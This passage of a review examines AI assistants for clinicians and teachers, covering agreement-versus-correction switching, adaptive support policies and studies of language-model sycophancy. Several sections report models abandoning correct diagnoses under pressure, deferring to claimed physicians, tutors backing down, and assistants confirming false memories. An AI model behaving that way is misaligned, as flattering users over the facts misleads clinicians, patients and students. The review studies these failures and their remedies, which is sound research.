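The distances measure how far apart the AIs' internal settings are. φ is the angle between the adjustments needed for the two goals, so the last factor is positive only when the goals conflict. λ compares the curvature of the two kinds of loss, and κ equals 2α − 1, where α is the expert's accuracy when confident. As the AI approaches the best agreeing version, the second distance shrinks towards zero. If the goals still conflict at that point, the loss on the other goal for each further gain in agreement grows without limit.

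This result applies to fairly simple statistical models. A large neural network might learn to recognise which cases make experts feel confident and treat them differently, as the switching system does with two separate AIs. In the admissions simulation, the switching system also had each applicant's group as an input, while the single AI had only grades and scores, so some of the switching system's gain may come from the extra information.

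### How the switching works

Ideally, the assistant would know whether the expert is confident about each case. Her confidence is hard to observe, so Amin, Yin and Khanna proposed training the agreeing AI and the correcting AI separately, having both answer each case, and showing the expert the answer from whichever AI is more confident. They expect the agreeing AI to be most confident on the cases where people are confident, because it learned from people's answers to those cases.

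They proved that this shortcut comes within a small margin, ε, of switching with full knowledge of the expert's confidence. They assumed that when the expert is confident, the agreeing AI is always at least as confident as the correcting AI. They also assumed that whenever the shortcut picks the agreeing AI for an unsure expert, that AI is at most ε less accurate than the correcting AI. These are demanding conditions, and a developer would have to check them for each new task.

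A second theorem describes when switching helps most. Its gain over a single AI is at least

½ × κ × μ × p(1 − p) × D²,

where p is the share of confident cases, D is the distance between the two AIs, and μ measures how quickly losses grow as an AI moves away from its best settings. The gain is largest when confident and unsure cases are equally common and call for very different AIs. An expert who is almost always sure, or almost never, would gain little. But this formula treats agreement on confident cases as a success even when the expert is wrong, so it does not measure accuracy alone.

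For a more realistic test, the researchers used photographs of five everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and five dog breeds, which they often confuse. In a pilot study, people had given 4,644 labels to 500 of these images. The researchers used the labels to simulate human answers and estimate human confidence for the rest. No live user saw the assistant's advice, and the researchers applied their own rule for when a person follows it.

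| Assistant | AI alone | Simulated person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Agreeing AI | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Correcting AI | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single AI trained for team performance | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Switching, by the shortcut | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The simulated people scored 65.1% alone. The reported relative gains from switching are up to 9% over a standard AI (6.0 percentage points) and 6% over a single AI trained for team performance (4.2 percentage points).

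The simulated people followed the same rule the researchers used to design the assistant, so the test could not show whether real people behave that way. Switching also made the AI much more accurate (82.6%, compared with 69.9% for the standard one), which probably accounts for some of the pair's gain. The pair did 7.5 points worse than the switching AI would have done alone, so it did not achieve complementarity. The assistant estimated confidence from how much different people agreed about similar images, so it did not adapt to individuals.

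### Trust that the advice has not earned

Trusting the agreeing AI made simulated people less accurate. They scored 60.7% with it, 4.4 points lower than they did alone. It had earned their trust by agreeing with them about gas pumps and parachutes, and they then followed its advice on dog breeds, which was worse than their own guesses. In the formula, A was larger than U, so more trust led to more errors. In the earlier example, an agreeing AI that was right on only 50% of unsure cases would lower the expert's score from 70% to about 65%.

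Research with live participants supports the assumption that agreement builds trust. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) describes an experiment that varied how often advisers agreed with participants separately from how often the advisers were right. Without feedback on the correct answers, participants' trust ratings rose with agreement and showed no effect of accuracy. Agreement still mattered when participants got feedback. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that people also relied more on a single AI assistant when its different sources of advice agreed with each other, although this agreement gave no information about whether the AI was correct.

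Feedback can partly correct the effect of agreement on trust. In the first experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants learned the right answer after each question, and within a few rounds they were adjusting their reliance to the assistant's accuracy. Clinicians and teachers often learn the outcome late or never, so agreement may shape their trust for much longer.

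The assumption that confident experts ignore advice has weaker support. In the radiology experiment described earlier, AI predictions worsened the readings of radiologists who had been confident that nothing was there, so some of them must have changed their answers. If confident experts sometimes change their minds, an assistant that agrees with them misses a chance to correct their errors, and the model doesn't account for this. Those errors can be the most dangerous, since a clinician who feels sure has little reason to order another test, and the AI's agreement may make her surer.

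How much this matters depends on how selective the corrections are. The correcting AI in the example contradicted the expert in 40% of her confident cases, although she was wrong in only 20%. At least half of its contradictions were mistakes, so some loss of trust was justified. A more selective AI might contradict her in only 10% of confident cases and be right every time, while still being right in 85% of the unsure ones. If she ignored all of its corrections when confident, the pair would score 81.3%, almost as much as with switching. If she accepted half of them, the pair would score 83.8%, which is better than switching, and the AI would never endorse an answer it had grounds to reject. However, an AI that reliably picks out an expert's confident errors is hard to build.

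An assistant could also give no advice when the expert is confident. It would then avoid contradicting her without confirming her mistakes. In the model, it would do at least as well as an assistant that agreed with her. It is an open question whether real experts would trust an assistant that is often silent.

### When medical and teaching AIs give in

The agreeing AI is designed to agree, but language models often agree without anyone intending it, which is the sycophancy defined earlier. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models with requests for false statements that treated two names for the same drug as different drugs. For example, one request was to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is a brand of acetaminophen. The models could match the names correctly when asked, yet GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with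 all 50 requests.

Those models are old, but newer ones also change their answers to match a clinician's. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Qwen3.7-plus and Claude Sonnet 5 on 308 clinical questions, using prompts that included an answer chosen by a clinician. When that answer differed from its own, Claude Sonnet 5 switched to it 3.5% of the time if the clinician was a medical student and 14.4% if the clinician was a specialist. Some deference to specialists makes sense, since they are right more often, but the prompts identified these clinicians only by job title. When the student's answer was correct, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 4.2 points lower than when the prompt included no clinician's opinion.

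Arguments persuaded the models more than rank did. When the researchers told the models that their correct answers were wrong and gave plausible but invented arguments for other answers, the models abandoned about 30% of the correct ones. An experienced clinician may be able to argue well for a wrong answer, so an easily persuaded assistant may agree with her when she needs correcting.

*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with downloadable weights on false medical claims in 1.2 million trials. The models gave in in about 7% of trials where the user challenged a correct answer they had already given, and in 2.5% where the false claim came with the question. These rates are lower than in some other tests. After a challenge, the models gave in 9.0% of the time to users who claimed to be physicians and 5.1% of the time to laypeople. After adjusting for differences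 between questions and models, the odds of giving in were 2.62 times higher for users who claimed to be physicians. The rate after a challenge also varied widely by model, from 0.4% to 14.1%.

Counting only how often a model adopts the user's answer misses cases where pushback can make it switch to a different wrong answer. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) had nine AI models diagnose written cases while a simulated patient insisted on a false diagnosis and added no new symptoms. The models adopted the patient's diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations and moved to a third diagnosis in another 19.5%. When the patient expressed doubt without suggesting a diagnosis, the models changed their leading diagnosis 65% of the time.

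The most resistant models in that study were Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, then the free versions of two widely used assistants. They adopted a plausible wrong diagnosis in 10.7% and 15.7% of conversations, respectively, but each still lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on exam-style questions after three rounds of pressure. The researchers had turned off the models' extended reasoning, which might have changed the results, and real patients argue in less technical language. The pressure also came from patients rather than clinicians. But if an expression of doubt alone can change a diagnosis, a clinician who asks "are you sure?" to test the assistant may get a new answer that gives her no information about the case.

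AI systems that interpret medical images show the same weakness. *EchoBench* (2025) reported sycophancy rates above 60% for most of the systems it tested, and 46% for the best commercial one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The benchmark was built to be challenging, so these rates do not show how often the problem arises in a clinic.

Experiments in education have mostly tested how AI tutors respond to students. In *Check My Work?* (2025), GPT-4.1-nano was up to 15% more accurate when a simulated student mentioned the right answer, and less accurate when the student mentioned a wrong one. The accuracy of more capable models changed less. A tutor influenced in this way gives the most help to students who already know the answer and can reinforce the misconceptions of those who do not.

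*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) gives an example from economics. A tutor correctly explained that, in the standard labour market model, a wage set above equilibrium can leave more people seeking work than there are jobs. When the student objected that this contradicted their notes, the tutor backed down, saying that "Economics can have different models". That is true, but it did not tell the student what the standard model predicts. An assistant could give a similarly evasive answer to a teacher checking a marking scheme, although these experiments do not test how assistants respond to teachers.

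### Does knowing the user make it worse?

An adaptive assistant needs information about its user, and most of the evidence suggests that this information increases sycophancy. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real chatbot conversations from 38 US university students. They then gave five AI models ten descriptions of personal conflicts, adapted from online posts where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a response as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the poster had done anything wrong.

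Adding a short AI-written memory profile based on a student's conversations raised the rate of sycophantic responses by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Adding the conversations themselves raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points, respectively. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the response, which Jain and colleagues suspect mattered more than the information about the user. Memory does not always increase sycophancy, since GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either the profile or the conversations.

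The largest comparison, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), tested 14 AI models on 3,298 messages from invented users. It counted agreement as a failure only when the user's claim needed correction or qualification. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. All 14 models showed an increase, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of a different user had little effect, which suggests that the models were responding to a match between the profile and the claim.

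Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately most often with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, at 34.2%, compared with 14.0% for users who seemed open to it. The scoring took openness into account, so the models' behaviour may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap suggests that some assistants already give way where the user seems surest, as the agreeing AI does.

Neither study tested an assistant that had learned about a particular clinician or teacher. Zhu and colleagues came closer by giving models a made-up record of nine earlier cases. When the record showed the physician right every time and the AI wrong every time, Claude Sonnet 5 switched from a correct answer to the physician's wrong one 11.1% of the time, compared with 1.6% without a record. It also switched from a wrong answer to the physician's correct one 69.5% of the time, compared with 32.2%.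 An accurate record could therefore help an assistant decide when to defer to the physician or teacher, but a record that counts every accepted note or unchallenged decision as correct could mislead it.

*OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants with memory, also tests whether an assistant will confirm a "memory" that is not in its records. If a clinician misremembers what she told the assistant about a patient last week, an assistant with this flaw could confirm her mistake.

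Learning from users' preferences is another possible cause, but the evidence for it is weaker than many accounts suggest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets of human choices between AI responses. People chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. This preference was often strongest when the user was right. The choices were made by online users and paid annotators, and experts may choose differently.

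Instructions to an automated judge can also favour agreement. When the researchers asked an AI to write scoring rules for "supportiveness", the rules penalised responses that challenged the user. They trained a small language model on these rules and 19 other sets chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases on average, compared with 36.9% when they reversed the rules. The effect is modest, but a school that trains an assistant to give supportive feedback should check that its scoring rules still reward corrections.

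### What reduces sycophancy

One promising approach is to withhold the user's opinion and profile from the assistant until it has reached an answer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, telling the AI to think independently was not enough. A system could instead give the AI the case first and the doctor's answer only after the AI has reached its own. Jain and colleagues similarly suggest comparing personalised responses with ones produced without any context, to detect when personalisation has changed the AI's advice.

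Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend restricting or leaving out the profile when a task calls for factual correction. In their tests, inappropriate agreement rose by 7.0 points over the level with no profile when the profile came directly before the question, but by 2.4 points when about 32,000 tokens of maths, science and coding text separated the two. An assistant could still use the profile to adjust layout, level of detail or timing, none of which requires a different diagnosis or grade.

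When Ping and colleagues put the verified answer in the AI's instructions, the rate at which it gave in after a challenge fell only from 7.8% to 6.3%. When the false claim came with the question instead, the rate fell more, from 3.7% to 1.3%. Looking up a guideline may therefore improve an assistant's first answer without ensuring that it keeps that answer when challenged.

Chen and colleagues had more success with requests based on a false premise when they told the AI that it could refuse and prompted it to recall the relevant facts. With both hints, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 94% of the illogical drug requests and explained why. Training GPT-4o mini on 300 examples raised its refusal rate for illogical requests about a new set of cancer drugs from 12% to 100%. But the trained model complied with only 15 of 20 valid requests, and a smaller model trained the same way complied with only 12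 of 20.

Medical training and larger model size also seem to help. In the simulated consultations of Manoranjan and colleagues, the general version of Gemma changed its leading diagnosis in 79.2% of conversations where the patient proposed a plausible alternative, while a medically trained version still did so in 48.3%. Warning the user is less promising. Manoranjan and colleagues cite a study by Ibrahim and colleagues in which warning labels changed how people saw a sycophantic AI but not how much it influenced them.

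An assistant also has to accept correction when the expert is right, so developers should not train it simply to keep its answer whenever an expert disagrees. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, when GPT-4o was wrong, it changed its answer 89.8% of the time if a specialist gave it the correct answer with valid reasons, and 36.4% of the time if the specialist gave only the answer. An assistant that ignored such reasons would be less sycophantic, but it would keep repeating errors that the clinician had already found. Tests of sycophancy therefore need to include both experts who are right and experts who are wrong, and score the assistant on how well it tells them apart.

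## Can an assistant learn when and how to help each person?

An assistant can adapt to its user without changing its answer. It can vary whether it shows the answer, whether it gives reasons, and whether it waits until the person has committed to her own view. Because the advice stays the same, it is less likely to drift toward the user's opinion. A support policy must still match the kind of help to the person and the case, which is difficult.

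Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard and other universities learned several such policies from data and tested them on 1,280 people. They released a preprint in 2024 and published the paper in ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction in 2026.

The participants chose which of two sets of exercises better suited a fictitious person. One such person was Daniel, an obese 31-year-old cook who wanted to lose weight and become more flexible. The choice for him was between pilates, tai chi and yoga, and running, dancing and rope skipping. An expert in kinesiology, the study of human movement, determined the right answers. Each depended on one of four considerations: the person's goal, medical condition, safety or suitable intensity. A simulated AI recommended the wrong set in a little over a quarter of the test questions, giving a true but irrelevant reason. The researchers recruited everyone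 online, mostly as paid participants, and did not look for clinicians.

### What the policy uses and what it chooses

Before each question, the system sums up the situation in five facts, which together form the "state":

- whether the person scores high or low on need for cognition, a trait that reflects how much someone enjoys effortful thinking
- whether she got more than half of three opening questions right without help
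- whether she has so far done well on the consideration that decides this question
- which of the four considerations that is
- whether the AI is right

These facts combine into 64 possible states. The last fact stands in for the AI's uncertainty, but the researchers took it from the answer key. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since a real assistant has no answer key to show when it is wrong.

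In each state, the policy picks one of the four kinds of help: none, a recommendation with an explanation, the explanation alone ("pilates supports flexibility goals"), or a button that reveals both the recommendation and the explanation.

A score called the reward defines what counts as success:

reward = (1 − λ) × p + λ × d.

Here p is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly, and d is 1 if she later answers a question about the same consideration correctly without help. The designer sets λ between 0 and 1 to weigh learning against immediate accuracy.

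### Learning from 142 people's records

The policies were trained on records from 142 people, who each answered 33 questions, 24 of them with help chosen roughly at random. This produced 3,408 records for 256 combinations of state and help, an average of about 13 per combination. Learning a policy from stored records is called offline reinforcement learning. It is safer than experimenting on users as they work, because designers can inspect the finished policy before anyone depends on it.

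The learning method, Q-learning, keeps a table with one number for every combination. Q(s, a) is the estimated total reward from giving help *a* in state *s*. The algorithm goes through the records and adjusts the relevant number after each one:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The reward for this record is r, and s′ is the person's state at the next question. The "max" term is the highest estimate for any kind of help in that next state. The step size α controls how far one record can move the estimate, and γ controls how much future rewards count.

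Suppose the table gives 0.60 for showing a recommendation in a certain state, α is 0.1, and only the current answer matters, so γ is 0. If the person answered correctly in the next record for that combination, r is 1 and the new estimate is 0.60 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.64. A wrong answer would have lowered it to 0.54. The researchers ran through the records 200 times, with progressively smaller steps, until the estimates settled. The finished policy gives the help with the highest estimate in the current state.

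Buçinca and colleagues trained an accuracy policy (λ = 0, γ = 0), a learning policy (λ = 1, γ = 0.99) and, for the second experiment, a combined policy (λ = 0.5, γ = 0). When γ is 0, the method reduces to a contextual bandit, which picks the best option for the present situation and ignores how today's help might change the person's later behaviour. They chose reinforcement learning largely because it can account for such later effects, but only their learning policy did so.

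### More accurate decisions

In the first experiment, 316 people received help from the accuracy policy, the learning policy or a fixed assistant that always showed a recommendation with an explanation. The second experiment had 964 people and added the combined policy, a fixed assistant that showed only explanations, and help chosen at random. People assigned to a learned policy got the version trained for their level of need for cognition. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions while the assistant was available.

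| | Exp. 1, high need for cognition | Exp. 1, low | Exp. 2, high | Exp. 2, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy policy | 75 | 70 | 75 | 77 |
| Combined policy | – | – | 72 | 73 |
| Learning policy | 66 | 68 | 67 | 68 |
| Always recommendation and explanation | 67 | 65 | 69 | 67 |
| Always explanation only | – | – | 69 | 70 |
| Random help | – | – | 68 | 68 |
| AI alone | 71 | 71 | 73 | 73 |

The accuracy policy beat the usual fixed assistant by 5 to 10 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant in both groups and both experiments. This is good evidence that varying the help can improve decisions, at least on this task.

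Complementarity was less consistent. In the first experiment, only people high in need for cognition achieved it, scoring 75% with the AI, compared with 59% on their own and 71% for the AI alone. In the second, only people low in need for cognition did. Harvard's engineering school says complementarity occurred "in many cases", which somewhat overstates the results, since only one group achieved it in each experiment.

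### Adapting to the case or to the person

The accuracy policies mostly showed the AI's recommendation or explanation when the AI was right and mostly hid them when it was wrong. The versions for the two groups did not differ by more than chance could explain. The most visible difference was that the policy for people low in need for cognition sometimes offered the button when the AI was wrong. In the training data, those people pressed it only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others, so offering it was nearly the same as giving no help.

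Most of the gain therefore seems to come from knowing when the AI is wrong, which depends on the case, not the user. An assistant could hide doubtful advice from everyone without learning anything about its users. The experiments did not include such an assistant, so they cannot show how much the information about each user added to the gain.

They also overstate what a real system could achieve, because a real AI can only estimate its own reliability. The first experiment's results allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. People were right about 59% of the time alone and about 37% of the time after a wrong recommendation with an explanation. The overall scores with the fixed assistant imply that they were right about 80% of the time after a correct one. If the AI is right in 71 of 100 cases, always showing its recommendation gives about 67.5 correct decisions, and hiding every wrong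 one gives about 73.9. If the AI's uncertainty flags only half of its errors, along with a tenth of its correct answers, hiding the recommendation in all those cases gives about 69.2 correct decisions, so roughly three quarters of the gain is lost.

### Learning is harder to improve than accuracy

Both experiments also tested people afterwards without help. In the first, people low in need for cognition got 66% of these questions right after using the learning policy and 56% after using the accuracy policy. People high in need for cognition got 61% right after using either policy. In the second experiment, the learning policy had no advantage over the accuracy policy in either group. Neither experiment showed the learning policy reliably beating the fixed assistant that always gave a recommendation.

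Buçinca and colleagues suggest two reasons. People had less opportunity to learn in the second experiment, which had 15 questions with the assistant instead of 21. Researchers also know of few kinds of help that teach people anything, so the policy had few good options to choose from. The most promising was an explanation without a recommendation, which leaves the person to work out the answer. In the second experiment, people low in need for cognition scored 66% unaided after receiving only explanations and 58% after receiving recommendations with explanations.

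But the same people also over-relied more when they saw only explanations. Some of them apparently thought about the explanation, learned a true fact from it, and then chose the wrong exercises because that fact misled them. This doesn't fit well with the common theory that people accept bad advice because they don't think about it. Encouraging people to engage with advice may teach them something without making them any better at rejecting bad advice.

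A much larger study of students suggests that learning is also hard to optimise because measurements of it are noisy. Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, examined an online science tutor that offers a hint, a paragraph of text or some other aid after a wrong answer. Students' success on a second attempt differed detectably between aids for about 70% of questions. Their estimated ability, which reflects how they did over the rest of the session, differed detectably for only 11%, even with hundreds of records for each aid.

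The two goals can also conflict. Schmucker and colleagues trained policies for each goal for 178 biology questions where the choice of aid affected estimated ability, then estimated the policies' effects from past data. Under the policy trained for second attempts, an estimated 67.2% of those attempts were correct and the average ability score was 0.250. Under the policy trained for ability, only 60.6% were correct, but the ability score was 0.332. A hint that gives away most of the answer helps with the current question but may do little for the next one. All these tests took place within a session, so they provide little evidence about whether professionals keep their skills over months of work.

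### Starting with no information about the person

The Harvard policies needed records from other people before they could help anyone. In *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2025) present Modiste, a tool that starts with no information about its user. It is also a contextual bandit, but it learns online, updating its policy after each decision the user makes.

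The more successful of Modiste's two versions uses similar past cases to choose how to help. Suppose a user faces a biology question. Modiste looks up the most similar questions she has already answered and finds that she got 60% of them wrong alone but only 20% wrong when she saw an AI's answer. It would normally show her the AI's answer this time. It also has to try kinds of help that it has little data on, because otherwise a few unlucky early results could make it stop offering a good option.

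Bhatt and colleagues tested Modiste with 80 people recruited online. Thirty of them identified animals in 100 images, alone, with a model's prediction or with a summary of other people's answers. The other 50 answered 60 quiz questions on elementary mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy, alone or with answers from a 2022 language model. After every decision, participants learned whether their answer and any support they had seen were right.

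Bandit algorithms like Modiste's usually learn from thousands of interactions, but the researchers found in pilot studies that 60 to 100 decisions, taking 20 to 40 minutes, were about as many as they could reasonably ask for. They compared the policies on the last ten decisions, after most of the learning was done. This comparison shows how good the policy became, but not how poorly chosen help affected people while Modiste was still learning.

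### When is one policy for everyone enough?

On the image task, the better version of Modiste led to significantly fewer errors than any fixed form of support. It also beat a single policy for everyone, set by majority vote among the policies learned from ten earlier people. On the quiz, both versions beat working alone but did no better on average than always showing the language model's answer.

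Simulations help explain the difference. Bhatt and colleagues first recorded how well a few real people did with and without each kind of support, then simulated users with the same strengths and weaknesses. They sorted the simulated users into three groups: those for whom support made no difference, those for whom one option was always best, and those for whom the best option varied by topic. The table shows how far error on the quiz was above the lowest each simulated user could have achieved, in percentage points.

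| Simulated user | Always alone | Always with AI | One learned policy for all | Modiste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support makes no difference | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One option is best throughout | 18 | 18 | 19 | 5 |
| Best option varies by topic | 22 | 12 | 12 | 5 |

Modiste's advantage was statistically significant only for users whose best option varied by topic. For users with one best option, the average advantage looks just as large, but a fixed policy does very well for some and very badly for others. Using Modiste to learn each person's best option adds little if a designer already knows that nearly everyone is better off with the AI, as most of the real quiz participants were.

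The result on the image task is also weaker evidence for personalising than it seems, because the best kind of help for each image type was the same for every participant. The researchers had corrupted some images so that people would do best alone on birds, with the model on deer and cats, and with other people's answers on horses and frogs. Modiste had to learn this pattern separately for each person, but a better single policy for everyone could probably have done as well. The sample was also small, with only five people using each version.

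Some quiz participants were good at mathematics, where the language model was weak, and Modiste often learned not to show them the model's answers to those questions. A current model would make few mistakes in elementary mathematics, so withholding its answers would help hardly anyone. As AI improves, this kind of personalisation will matter mainly on tasks where the AI still makes mistakes that some users would not.

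The tutoring study is the largest test of personalising, though it involved students, not professionals. When Schmucker and colleagues tried their common policy in 166,000 live practice sessions, it clearly beat choosing help at random. In biology, correct second attempts rose from 58.5% to 68.3%. They then used past data to check whether adapting the choice of help to a student's ability, response times and other characteristics would improve results further. They found a significant benefit for only four of about 7,500 aids, so the common policy captured nearly all the benefit they could detect. However, most of the questions tested recall, and personalising may matter more where students need deeper understanding.

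### Finding out who over-relies

Personal information might be more useful if it described how someone responds to advice. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that a person's rate of over-reliance stayed stable during a study, but personality questionnaires predicted it poorly. An assistant may therefore have to observe how people respond to wrong advice.

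*Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025) measured over-reliance with "probe questions", on which the AI deliberately gave a wrong answer. Participants played doctors who had 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as possible by solving logic puzzles. In a first study with 147 people, the researchers could tell from two easy probes, with 92% accuracy, whether someone was in the more or the less over-reliant half.

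In a second study, with 526 people, the assistant used two probes to choose a policy for each person. It hid uncertain advice from people who over-relied on the assistant. It showed the others nearly all its advice, because they tended to check it, and ruling out a wrong answer can save time. The researchers also gave some people the policy meant for the opposite group, to test whether matching the policy to the person matters. The exercise studies lacked this comparison.

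Personalising the assistant helped people who over-relied on the AI. They scored 3 points above the AI with the policy meant for their group, and 3 points below it with either the other group's policy or a fixed assistant that always showed its advice first. The remaining participants scored 5 points above the AI with their own group's policy and 8 or 9 points above it with the alternatives, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all participants, people scored 4 points above the AI with either the personalised policy or the fixed assistant. A designer could keep the benefit by adapting only for people who over-rely and giving everyone else the fixed assistant, though Swaroop and colleagues did not test that combination.

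The help people received early on also seemed to change how they used the AI later. Among people who had not over-relied on the probes, those who then got the personalised policy followed wrong advice 41% of the time in the second half, compared with 18% for those who kept getting random help. The researchers think that seeing a mixture of help for longer taught people to check the AI's answers. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests a weakness in any policy that classifies people once and assumes they won't change. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a more flexible approach that tracks the user's trust as it changes and reduces over-reliance with measures such as forced pauses.

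Giving deliberately wrong advice about a real patient would be unacceptable. A hospital could instead put such advice into training cases, or add test cases to routine work and reveal them immediately afterwards, much as airports test baggage screeners. Clinicians might behave differently if they knew a case was a test.

### Would this work for experts?

The form of help matters to experts too, but results from games and online tasks may not predict which form they need. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), 1,600 people played a game about containing wildfires. An AI limited which actions they could take, and a bandit algorithm tuned how much choice they had. Players with this help did about 30% better than people playing alone and just over 2% better than the AI.

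Ruling out options worked less well with physicians. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared several forms of advice on difficult written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Physicians who saw one recommended treatment made better decisions than those who saw a list of options to avoid. However, no form of advice significantly improved on the physicians' unaided decisions, and the AI tended to do worse than they did. A support policy could have learned to prefer the single recommendation, but showing no advice might have worked just as well.

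Researchers have only begun to compare adaptive and fixed support for clinicians directly. In *Adaptive AI-Assisted Healthcare Delivery to Improve Access and Affordability*, an abstract for a 2026 conference of the health economics society ISPOR, Han reports an experiment with physicians, residents and medical students on simulated cases. Adaptive support improved their accuracy and made them less likely to accept wrong advice. The abstract doesn't include the number of participants or the size of the effects, so the evidence is preliminary. The support included uncertainty cues and prompts about risk, and it may have adapted more to the case than to the clinician.

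A policy can learn about an individual expert only if she makes enough similar decisions. A teacher marking an exam may grade a hundred answers to the same question in a weekend, and a radiologist may read a hundred chest X-rays in a few days. A family doctor could take years to see that many cases of an uncommon disease, and by then both she and the AI would have changed. Pooling records from many doctors would speed up learning, as it did in the exercise studies, but would produce a policy for a type of doctor rather than for each individual. Learning a policy would also require a hospital to vary the help at random for a while, or to let the system experiment, so some patients' doctors would receive help that turns out to be worse.

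The policy also needs prompt feedback on whether each decision was right. Modiste updates after every answer, and the exercise policies keep a running record of how well the person has done on each consideration. Both used questions that had an answer key. A doctor may wait weeks for a test result, and her results can be a biased sample. If she sends a patient for a biopsy, she learns whether the mole was cancerous, but if she reassures the patient, she may never find out. A policy trained only on the biopsied cases could be badly wrong about where she needs help.

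The reward has to reflect what matters in the work. In the exercise studies, every wrong answer carried the same penalty, but missing a case of sepsis is usually far worse than ordering an unnecessary blood test. A reward based only on accuracy also ignores the time that help takes and does not favor help that teaches. Adding those goals means deciding how much weight to give them. A hospital that sets λ to 0.5 gives a correct answer today the same weight as a correct unaided answer later, though its patients might reasonably prefer a different balance.

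Buçinca and colleagues argue that users, not managers, should choose the system's objectives. They also want users to control which personal information it tracks, because if it records someone's skill or willingness to think hard, an employer could use that record against them. Giving users this control could leave the policy with less information, but in these studies the most useful information was whether the AI was likely to be wrong, and an assistant can estimate that without storing personal information.

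## Does fitting advice to individual clinicians improve medical decisions?

The support policies described so far changed how people received advice. An assistant can also change what it advises, and about which patients, to suit one clinician. It can try to correct her usual errors or to match the way she works. The most detailed method for correcting errors comes from Wolczynski and colleagues, whose adviser gives no advice when the expected benefit is too small.

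### When silence beats correct advice

The TeamRules method collects data on practice cases, where a mistake can't hurt anyone. The clinician gives a diagnosis and her confidence in it, and a general-purpose AI does the same. She then keeps or changes her diagnosis. The system learns to predict from the two confidence levels whether she will accept advice that contradicts her diagnosis.

The adviser itself is a list of if-then rules, each predicting disease or no disease for patients with certain characteristics. Training starts with an empty list, which leaves every decision to the clinician. The algorithm then adds, removes or replaces rules, looking for the list that gives the lowest expected loss across the training cases. When the adviser contradicts the clinician, the expected loss for that case is

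a × (loss if she follows the advice) + (1 − a) × (loss if she keeps her answer) + α.

Here a is the probability that she accepts the advice, and α is the loss from the time and effort she spends resolving the disagreement. If the adviser agrees with her or gives no advice, the only loss is from her own answer.

In a yes-or-no diagnosis, one side of every disagreement is right. Let q be the probability that it is the AI, and count each wrong diagnosis as a loss of 1. It then follows from the formula that contradicting her is worthwhile only if

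a × (2q − 1) > α.

The term in brackets is the AI's chance of being right minus hers.

Suppose ten contradictions count as much as one wrong diagnosis (α = 0.1). A clinician has ruled out heart disease in 100 patients who all have it, and the AI's confidence that they do is 100% (q = 1). But she is so sure of herself that she accepts only 8% of contradictions. If the AI never contradicts her, the loss is 100. If it contradicts her every time, it corrects eight diagnoses, but 92 remain wrong and the 100 contradictions add 10, so the loss is 102. The AI should therefore not contradict her, even though its advice would be right every time.

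Few hospitals would accept that result, with good reason. It depends on how much value is placed on her time. If missing heart disease counts three times as much, the eight corrections are worth 24 and easily justify the interruptions. The method also allows only two options, advice or silence, whereas a hospital could ask a second doctor. Finally, the formula assumes that silence doesn't affect the clinician. Once she learns that the adviser usually speaks up when she is wrong, she may take its silence as agreement.

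The rule also depends on good estimates of who is right. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* also says that an assistant should leave the clinician alone by default, but notes that AI confidence is least reliable in rare and unusual cases. An assistant that relies on its confidence may interrupt her over an odd-looking but easy scan and say nothing about a familiar-looking scan that it has misread.

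### Tests on simulated doctors

Wolczynski and colleagues tested TeamRules on heart disease records, loan applications and fictional employee records, using only simulated experts. They mainly compared it with a standard adviser trained only for accuracy, which gave its answer in every case.

In one heart disease test, the simulated doctor was right 83% of the time and the standard adviser 78%. The adviser made the doctor's decisions worse even when there was no penalty for disagreements. TeamRules used the same kind of model and either improved the decisions or avoided making them worse. In other tests, the standard adviser was more accurate than the simulated expert but could still do more harm than good once disagreements were penalized.

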